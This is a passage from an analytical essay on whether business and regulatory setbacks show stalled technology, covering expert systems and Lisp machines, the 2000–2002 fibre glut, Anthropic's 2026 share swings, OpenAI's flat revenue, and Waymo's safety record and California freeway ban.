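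One cause was that ordinary computers had become good enough. Symbolics machines still ran Lisp faster in 1988, but general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun were much cheaper and sold in far larger numbers, which paid for faster development. Lisp machines became cheaper too. Texas Instruments' Explorer cost about $40,000 when it was introduced in 1984. In 1988 the company announced a Macintosh with a Lisp chip that ran about two and a half times as fast and cost between $15,000 and $25,000. Performance per dollar had risen roughly four to seven times in four years.

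Sales of an expensive specialised machine are more likely to fall when ordinary machines are improving quickly than when they have stopped improving. The collapse in sales was therefore, if anything, evidence that computer hardware was still improving, and the likelihood ratio for a plateau was below 1.

Other causes had little to do with technical progress. By 1987 most people who wanted a Lisp machine already had one. Symbolics had signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need, and its two top executives fought over strategy until the board forced both out. Graylin and colleagues also link part of the lost demand to the end of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which had paid for many expert systems projects.

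The companies that sold expert system software also lost heavily in 1987 and 1988. Cheaper workstations should have helped them, since their customers no longer had to buy a special computer, so their failure is better evidence against expert systems than the failure of Symbolics.

Government funding also fell. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* puts DARPA's funding for expert systems at $3.6 million to $5.2 million in 1986–88 and $3 million in 1989–90, though these figures are second-hand. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $1 billion that the Defense Department spent on Strategic Computing as a whole over ten years. DARPA also abandoned the programme's flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. DARPA cut back because of disappointing results, general budget cuts and its leaders' growing preference for high-performance numerical computing.

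### Chess, speech and neural networks in the same years

Chess gives the longest continuous measure of an AI capability. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other on standard hardware. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts the best rating for each year since 1985. That rating was about 1,830 in 1985, 2,140 in 1990 and 2,420 in 1997. By the Elo formula, the best program of 1990 would have scored about 86 percent of the points against the best of 1985. The yearly gain was smaller in the 1990s, but programs kept improving throughout the slump.

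The strongest chess computers were research machines that did not appear on this list. In 1988 Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat it easily the next year. In 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, defeated Kasparov in a match under tournament time controls. Computer ratings have kept rising since. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program reached 3,558 in July 2020, while the highest human rating is 2,882.

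*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from faster hardware. Chess programs choose moves mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, so a faster chip lets them look further ahead. The cheap computing power that ruined the Lisp machine makers therefore made chess programs stronger, but it did little for expert systems.

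Speech recognition, one of the successful parts of Strategic Computing, also improved. In 1976 the best of DARPA's earlier systems could recognise about a thousand words, but only because its builders had programmed in the sentences people were allowed to say. By 1990 Sphinx, another Carnegie Mellon system, handled a similar vocabulary from speakers it had not been trained on. It got about 4 percent of words wrong when a grammar limited which words could follow each other, and about 18 percent without one. Sphinx learned the statistics of speech from recordings, so nobody had to write rules for every sound.

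Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, were recovering from years of neglect. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. By 1990 a team at Bell Labs had used it to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Their network misread about 1 percent of digits when the 9 percent with the least certain readings were excluded.

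These examples may give too favourable a picture, because people remember the fields that succeeded. Grace warns that some of her data come from problems that attracted attention because progress on them had been fast. She also found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy for several kinds of machine learning. But the chess ratings began before anyone knew whether chess programs would succeed, and DARPA tested competing speech systems on common tasks.

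### What an observer in 1990 could have concluded

By 1990 there was good evidence that expert systems built from hand-written rules had stalled. Soloway and colleagues had published their figures on XCON in 1987, and DEC's staffing showed how much work it took to maintain even a successful system. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had argued in 1986 that experts rely largely on intuition they cannot put into rules, so rule-based programs would fall short of them. Their prediction held up well. Rule-based software survived, but mostly as a feature of databases and other ordinary programs.

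Observers could learn almost nothing more about the rest of AI from the failure of the expert system companies. Once hand-written rules had stalled, those companies would have lost money whether or not speech recognition was improving. Observers had to check error rates to see whether speech recognition was getting better. Similarly, anyone assessing recent claims of diminishing returns from pretraining needs to check separately whether other methods are improving.

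Expert systems were easy to confuse with AI as a whole because the public used the two names almost interchangeably. At its peak in the late 1980s, the term "expert systems" appeared in English-language books about as often as "artificial intelligence". Researchers also encouraged the confusion. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss attempts to build learning programs from random networks. People who worked on neural networks often called their field pattern recognition or machine learning, so a survey of "AI" could easily have missed them.

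Sceptics of AI as a whole still had a reasonable case in 1990. Playing chess and reading postal codes are narrow tasks, and success at them did not show that a computer could acquire common sense. Nobody had a good measure of general ability, and no method was close to producing such ability. The slump may also have slowed research by reducing funding, although in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily through the same years.

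One could reasonably conclude from the available measures that expert systems had stalled while several other methods were improving, but not which of those methods would matter most. Neural networks came to dominate AI only after their breakthrough in computer vision in 2012.

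## The telecommunications crash of 2000 to 2002 and the AI investment boom

Symbolics lost customers partly because ordinary computers were improving so fast. At the end of the 1990s, telecommunications companies got into similar trouble on a far larger scale. They raised money to lay optical fibre across the United States because they expected demand for data to exceed any capacity they could build. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send much more data down each fibre, and by 2002 the country had far more capacity than anyone could use.

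The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom, which owned the large Internet carrier UUNET, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after an accounting scandal. It was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history. *MINTS* (2009), an introduction to the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, estimates that well over $100 billion was wasted on American networks.

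During an investment cycle like this one, people can mistake heavy spending for proof of rapid growth. When the companies fail, people may wrongly conclude that the technology has failed too.

### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

During the boom, executives, officials and analysts repeatedly said that Internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every hundred days. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that this growth proved fibre could not catch up with demand within the next few years. Jack Grubman, a leading Wall Street telecommunications analyst, called companies that owned bandwidth "good values at any price".

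Traffic really did grow that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the later claim to an April 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce, which credited UUNET. In a second message three days later, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not the traffic everyone was sending.

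Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T Labs, showed in *Internet growth* that the claim was arithmetically impossible. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have raised that to about 240 million terabytes a month, or 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most of those users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

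Odlyzko estimated that American Internet traffic had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. He used "doubling" loosely, for anything from 70 to 150 percent a year, and much of his evidence was circumstantial because most carriers kept their traffic figures private. The Swiss academic network, SWITCH, published its figures. Traffic on its link from the United States grew by a steady 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001.

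The Swiss link also provided a test of Grubman's theory that new capacity creates its own demand. SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link in December 1998. Traffic rose quickly for a short while, then returned to its usual growth rate. Further expansions in 2000 had no major effect.

Good evidence against the claim existed before the crash. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had published their first estimate in 1998, and several consulting firms reached similar figures. In May 2000 UUNET's chief scientist, who was among those making the claim, said that the company's network was growing tenfold a year, but his own slides showed it growing sevenfold.

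### Five hundred times the capacity for four times the demand

In a December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko compared what the industry built with what its customers needed. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold. The capacity of each fibre grew about a hundredfold because of wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Total capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

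Fourfold growth may seem too low if Internet traffic was doubling every year, since four doublings make 16. But in 1997 the Internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls and private company networks used the rest, and they were growing more slowly. The last column of this table compounds the growth rates Odlyzko gives over four years:

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (total in 1997 = 100) |
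|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private company networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Investors believed a growth rate that was much too high, and they mistakenly applied it to the whole network instead of to the small part that carried the Internet.

The first mistake, believing that Internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, would have been enough by itself to justify laying the fibre. Four years contain 14.6 such periods, so traffic would have grown about 25,000-fold. The Internet alone would then have needed some 2,500 times the bandwidth of the entire 1997 network, and a 500-fold expansion would have been far too small.

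Even if the network had been full in 1997, demand in 2001 would have filled less than 1 percent of what the fibre could carry with the best equipment. By late 2002, traffic on all American Internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second, while a single fibre could carry 800. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all this traffic was worth about $2 billion a year at current prices, which could not support an industry that had spent so much on building.

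He blamed the crash on the engineers' success. In his words, "Technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans." If capacity per fibre had stopped improving in 1997, the industry would have had five times the capacity for four times the demand, and many of the companies might have survived. The bankruptcies were therefore poor evidence that the technology had stalled before the crash, and if anything suggested that it had kept improving.

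Investors in 1999 saw how quickly fibre was improving and assumed that customers would appear just as quickly. Odlyzko thought this assumption was wrong even for the Internet, where new services still took about a decade to spread widely. An observer in 2002 who saw too few customers and concluded that fibre had stopped improving would have made the same mistake in reverse.

### Traffic, prices and fibre after the crash

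Internet traffic grew almost as fast during the crash as before it. *Internet Traffic Growth*, a paper Odlyzko published in 2003, reports that traffic was still close to doubling every year. The table below lists his group's estimates of American backbone traffic beside transit prices per megabit per second from DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical And Projected*. Transit is the service of carrying a network's data to the rest of the Internet.

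| Year | Traffic in December (terabytes a month) | Transit price |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | $1,200 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | $675 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | $400 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | $200 |
| 2006 | 450,000–800,000 | $50 |
| 2008 | 1,200,000–1,800,000 | $12 |

The price fell by about 25 percent a year from 1998 to 2000 and by about 46 percent a year in the two years of the crash. Part of that faster fall was unrelated to engineering, because companies with idle networks and large debts will sell capacity for whatever they can get. But a glut cannot explain the later fall, which averaged about 37 percent a year from 2002 to 2008. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) gives a price of $0.08 in the main American and European cities, 1/2,500 of the 2002 price.

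These prices are approximate. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* notes that network engineers have always argued about them, because many contracts are confidential and the service varies between sellers. Odlyzko's figure for late 2002 was about $150, close enough to make the overall trend credible.

Traffic growth slowed to about 55 percent a year between 2002 and 2008, down from roughly 100 percent. But traffic measures how much people use the network, so by itself it cannot show whether the technology also improved more slowly.

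Capacity per fibre is a better measure of that, and its growth did slow. The best systems of 2002 sent 10 gigabits per second on each of 80 wavelengths, or 800 per fibre. Around 2010, manufacturers began selling equipment that sent 100 gigabits per second on each wavelength, or about 8,000 per fibre. That tenfold gain took eight years, after a hundredfold gain in four, so it counts as a plateau even though fibre kept improving.

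There are two plausible causes, and they are hard to separate. Engineers had already used most of the wavelengths their amplifiers could handle, so they had to find harder ways to add capacity. The glut also removed the reason to pay for better equipment, since any company that needed more capacity could use fibre already in the ground. Odlyzko noted in 2002 that capital markets had closed to the industry.

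Someone who predicted in 2002 that progress in fibre would slow would therefore have been partly right. But the bankruptcies supported that prediction only because a ruined industry buys less new equipment, which could slow future progress. They were not evidence that progress had already slowed. The same person would have been wrong about the price of sending data, which mattered more to most users.

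### Anthropic's shares in November 2026

Investors value a share by the profits they expect the company to make. A profit that will arrive in the future is worth less than the same profit today, and the usual formula is:

value today = future profit / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years until the profit arrives and *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, which rises with interest rates. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 a share in 15 years and nothing before that. If they demand 8 percent a year, a share is worth about $31.50. If interest rates rise and they demand 10 percent, it is worth about $23.90. The price has fallen by 24 percent even though nobody has changed their mind about the company or its technology.

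This effect is especially large for AI companies, because most of the profits investors hope for are many years away. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was worth about 40 times its previous year's sales even after its share price fell.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Five days later they fell below $83. They hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November, then climbed to $121.04 by the close on 3 December, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (新浪科技, 2026), on the Chinese news site Sina. On 4 December they were still about 45 percent above the offer price.

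Most of the explanations journalists and analysts gave for the fall in Anthropic's share price had little to do with Claude. The whole market was falling, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) mentions a wide sell-off in technology shares, rising interest rates and doubts about AI valuations. The chipmaker Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008. One fund manager thought that Anthropic, like most newly listed companies, had started out too expensive. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price, on their second day of trading in 2012.

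The share price also recovered for reasons unrelated to the company's research. BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price* links the rise of 27 November to a rally across the American market. Index funds also had to buy Anthropic shares once the company joined the index they tracked, whatever their managers thought of its models. One research firm estimated that such funds might buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Only a small part of the company was freely traded, so modest buying or selling could move the price a lot.

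Anthropic had released its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before trading began. Investors therefore had access to the same model when the shares cost $74 and when they cost $121. The fall was not a sign that AI had plateaued, because by the same reasoning the recovery eight days later would mean the plateau had ended, and a plateau lasts longer than that.

Share prices carry some information about capability, because investors would pay less for a company if they had good reason to expect its next models to disappoint. But so many other things move prices over two weeks that this effect is hard to detect, as it was when technology shares fell in August 2025. A long decline in one AI company's shares while its rivals' shares rose would be more informative, though mainly about that company's position among its competitors.

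### OpenAI's flat revenue

Revenue reflects demand for a product more directly than a share price does. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and about 20 percent below its expectations, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters and that customers had since stopped increasing their spending.

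Spending by OpenAI's customers after the new model came out is better evidence about the technology than Anthropic's share price. These customers already had accounts and could switch to the new model easily, so it would be surprising if a much better model had no effect on what they spent.

But GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it cannot explain why revenue was already flat in October. Other things also changed in the same weeks. Google released a well-received model called Neon in November and was gaining market share, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, at the start of December. Anthropic was already winning many business customers. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he was very impressed by how well OpenAI's system operated a computer.

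If customers were leaving OpenAI for better products, its flat revenue was partly a result of progress at other companies. Flat revenue would be evidence of a plateau in the field only if the leading companies all had it at the same time, and even then a price war could be the cause. GPT-6.2 also did better in direct tests than its reception suggested. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

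The revenue figure is also less reliable than it looks, because companies can choose how to calculate annualized revenue. It is usually the revenue from a short period extended over a full year. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds a projection of customer usage to its subscription revenue. A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI circulated in September 2026. The next month, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that someone had reached that figure by adding $20 billion to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

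Two flat months after a quarter of 50 percent growth may be a pause or the start of a longer flat period. OpenAI said its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising was growing rapidly. None of these figures measures what its models can do.

### Whether a long funding collapse would slow AI

A market slump might cause AI progress to slow later, even if it is a poor sign that progress has already slowed. AI companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, which they have to buy. When Anthropic's shares fell, Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, warned that a slower build-out of data centres could affect how fast the company develops.

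A company keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls. Anthropic kept the $93.5 billion from its offering when its shares dropped below $83. A lower share price hurts a company when it needs more money and has to sell shares cheaply or borrow at a higher rate. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in late 2026, even after lowering the target and its valuation. But it had about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to use up $45 billion that year, so at that rate it could continue for nearly three years without raising more money.

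Suppliers may feel a slump sooner. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares fell by 12 percent in CoreWeave, which rents computers to AI companies, and by 8 percent in Nvidia, though Nvidia's chief executive had also just faced a hostile Senate hearing. If investors stop financing companies like CoreWeave, AI developers may be unable to rent new computers even when they have the money.

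A collapse in AI funding would take a long time to affect users. Developers usually order chips and data-centre space months or years in advance. Manufacturing and installing the chips takes roughly six months to a year, and a large new data centre with its own power supply often takes one to three years to build. Training a leading model takes several months, and more training and testing follow before release. Some of these steps overlap, and work already paid for usually continues. If funding collapsed today, there would probably be little effect on next year's models, and the greatest effect would be on models released two or three years from now.

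How much they would suffer depends on how much AI progress comes from additional computing power. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 2.8 each year.

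With the lower figure for hardware, the combined gain is 4 × 2.8, or about 11-fold a year, which is three and a half doublings. Two of those doublings come from buying more computing and one and a half from better algorithms, so by this estimate purchased computing accounts for a little under 60 percent of progress. In its own analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch AI estimated that share at 60 to 95 percent.

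If purchases of computing stopped growing and nothing else changed, progress would fall from three and a half doublings a year to one and a half. That slowdown would be severe enough to count as a plateau, although models would still be improving.

The real effect could be larger or smaller. Progress in algorithms might slow too, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which need the same scarce chips. But newer chips do more for the same money, and companies short of computing power have a stronger reason to use it well. The estimates also come mostly from the period when developers improved models through pretraining, and the balance may have changed now that developers rely more on other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

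The telecommunications crash offers only limited reassurance about AI. Fibre lasts for decades, and Odlyzko wrote in 2002 that people should think of long-distance fibre as a free resource. Later companies could build on it after the original investors had lost their money. Odlyzko thought the surplus of routers and optical equipment was a smaller problem, partly because they soon become obsolete. AI chips are more like the routers. After a crash, researchers might be able to rent them cheaply for a few years, but someone would then have to pay for replacements.

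If a fall in funding slowed AI progress, companies would first cancel chip orders and leave data centres unfinished, then train their next models with less computing than planned. Test scores would improve more slowly only after that. Export controls can start the same sequence without a fall in funding. Anthropic's shares fell and recovered in two weeks, far too quickly for even the first of these steps to have affected its models.

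## Driverless cars from 2016 to 2026

In August 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would carry paying passengers in cars without steering wheels or pedals. Competitors made similar promises, and almost all of them missed their dates. Over the next decade driverless cars faced cautious regulators and impatient investors, but they also had trouble with some situations on the road. Observers had to work out how much each of these problems contributed to the delay.

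### The industry's retreat

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project (later Waymo), said in 2015 that he wanted driverless cars to be ready before his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence, in about 2020. By 2019 he was running another developer, Aurora, and expected the cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this as bad news for AI in general, because a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive. But Urmson was predicting how long the cars would take to spread, which also depends on prices, laws and how long people keep their old cars. His forecast is therefore a poor measure of what the software could do.

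Some developers gave up. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2020 Uber sold its driverless unit to Aurora, according to The Conversation. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture and one of the leading developers. The Week's *Are self-driving cars still an impossible dream?* quotes Ford's explanation that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off".

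*A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) predicted hard times for the whole field a week before the closure. Afterwards, Darrell Etherington of TechCrunch wrote that self-driving cars "aren't going to happen", by which he meant not in his readers' lifetimes or on an "omnipresent scale" (extract in Climateer Invest, *TechCrunch*, 2022). In Axios' *The automaker path to autonomous cars has changed* (2022), the columnist found that conclusion tempting but still expected to ride in driverless cars in old age.

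Ford's statement was about profit and scale as well as autonomy, and a company can abandon a working technology because it costs too much for too long. But the cars also had faults, and The Week noted that the best of them struggled with construction sites, animals, traffic cones and pedestrian crossings.

A year later, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The agency said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

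Naked Capitalism (December 2023) summarised a Guardian article in which the writer Christian Wolmar described the industry as in retreat, with Uber gone and Cruise struggling. Naked Capitalism asked how a technology that was nowhere near ready had got so far.

### Waymo's growth in the same years

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In November 2026 Fortune put the figure at more than half a million. By then Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

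The table shows how many miles Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver and how their injury crashes compared with estimates for human drivers.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | Too few miles to tell |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 82% fewer |
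| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |

These figures could not have settled the argument when Argo closed. Four months later, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. American drivers averaged about 3.3 such collisions per million miles. If collisions happen independently, a driver with that average has about a 36 percent chance of two or fewer in a million miles, so Waymo's lower count could easily have been luck.

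California published another direct measure every year. Companies had to report their test miles and how often a safety driver took over from the software. But the takeover rate also depended on where companies chose to test and how nervous their safety drivers were. California's revised rules replace these reports with reports of failures in the driving system, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

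Waymo published better evidence in December 2023, with results for 7.1 million miles, as The Verge later reported. Its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Naked Capitalism published its summary of Wolmar's article that same month. Wolmar was right that many companies were retreating, but by then safety data for the largest remaining service was public.

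### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same areas. Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower, which amounts to about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023 over the full distance.

The figure for Waymo's cars comes from crash reports that federal regulators require. It includes every crash in which the car made contact and somebody reported an injury, whoever was to blame.

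Waymo's researchers estimate the human rate from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves the mileage of two cars. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Finally, they divide the recorded rate by 0.68, because 32 percent of injury crashes are thought to go unreported. Without this last step, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 percent.

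Waymo does this analysis itself, and some safety advocates consider its data incomplete, according to Hawkins in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

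Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a fair comparison with them is hard. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

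The estimate of human crashes is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the estimated human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The estimated reduction in each city, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimated human rate.

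Waymo's cars have moved into new cities since 2023, while their safety advantage over human drivers has barely changed. Keeping the same crash rate on unfamiliar roads is itself an improvement. Other drivers also limit how far the rate can fall, because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which are now almost half of the total.

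### Why a capable car may still be unfit for release

Driving is easy most of the time, so a car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would seem perfect in a short demonstration. American drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. Over that distance, this car would make 130 dangerous mistakes, and if only one in a hundred of them hurt somebody, it would be more dangerous than the average driver.

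The same car could be reasonably safe with a person ready to take over, so companies could give impressive demonstrations in 2016 while they were still years from removing the driver. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the capability-reliability gap, and they expect it to hold back AI agents in offices too.

The remaining faults also get harder to find as a car improves. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, covers 60,000 miles a day. It would encounter a fault that occurs every 10,000 miles six times a day. A fault that occurs every million miles would appear about every 17 days, and one that occurs every 100 million miles about every four and a half years. Even if engineers fixed each fault as soon as they saw it, outsiders would see long periods in which the car seemed no closer to release.

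Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R*^*n*. To be 95 percent confident, the fleet must drive so far that a car only as safe as a human driver would have just a 5 percent chance of avoiding a death:

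*R*^*n* = 1 − 0.95, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996 and the logarithm of *R* is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet would take 400 years to drive.

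Even if the cars had been flawless, a fleet of that size that began testing in 2016 could not have met this standard before 2028. If regulators had insisted on it, there would have been a long delay whether or not the technology was improving, so the delay would not have been evidence about progress. Regulators did not insist, and Waymo opened its service in Phoenix after driving far fewer miles than the standard required.

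Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Observers could therefore learn something useful from injury rates as early as 2023. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but its safety figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether those miles were free of deaths.

### Places that treat the same car differently

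Comparing places with different rules can separate legal delay from technical delay, as economists showed with new medicines in Britain and the United States. In late 2025 Waymo offered driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta but was only testing in New York, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. New York State law still required a person behind the wheel. Since the same car was already carrying passengers elsewhere, the lack of driverless rides in New York was not evidence that the technology had stalled.

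The comparison is imperfect because New York has snowy winters. The cities in Waymo's safety analysis get hardly any snow, so its record there does not show how well the cars would drive in it. Even with permission, Waymo might not have been ready to drive in New York all year.

Arizona law did not cause the delay in Waymo's freeway service. The state allowed driverless cars with few conditions, but Waymo kept its public service in Phoenix off the freeways for the first five years because it was not yet satisfied that the cars were ready. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, written before freeway service began, pointed out that the cars still could not take passengers on freeways or in snow after some 20 years of development.

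After California suspended Cruise, Waymo continued to carry passengers on the same San Francisco streets, regulated by the same agency. The suspension was therefore evidence about Cruise, but only weak evidence about driverless cars in general. Outsiders could not measure how much safer Waymo's cars were than Cruise's, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The insurance institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

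### California's freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction sites for much of 2026. In May a passenger posted that his Waymo had driven through traffic cones and sped away from the police, and the company paused its freeway rides. In June Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones. Barmann (2026) reported at the end of July, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that Waymo had updated the software and that the cars would soon return to freeways.

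On 5 November three Waymo driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways because of "recurring incursions" into work zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

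This ban is evidence about the technology because the DMV was responding to a specific fault that had returned after a repair. The agency let Waymo keep operating on city streets, which would have been less likely if it distrusted driverless cars in general. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. A company confident in its software would have had less reason to stop those rides, though Waymo may have wanted to avoid trouble with other regulators.

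For someone who already knows about the incidents, the ban itself adds little. It shows only that the agency responsible considered them serious.

The incidents are good evidence that Waymo's cars were unreliable at freeway closures. They also suggest slow progress on that problem, since construction sites were already on The Week's list in 2022 and the summer's update did not solve it. But they do not contradict Waymo's 82 percent figure, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and a fault that hurt nobody would not appear in injury statistics.

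### How caution slows learning

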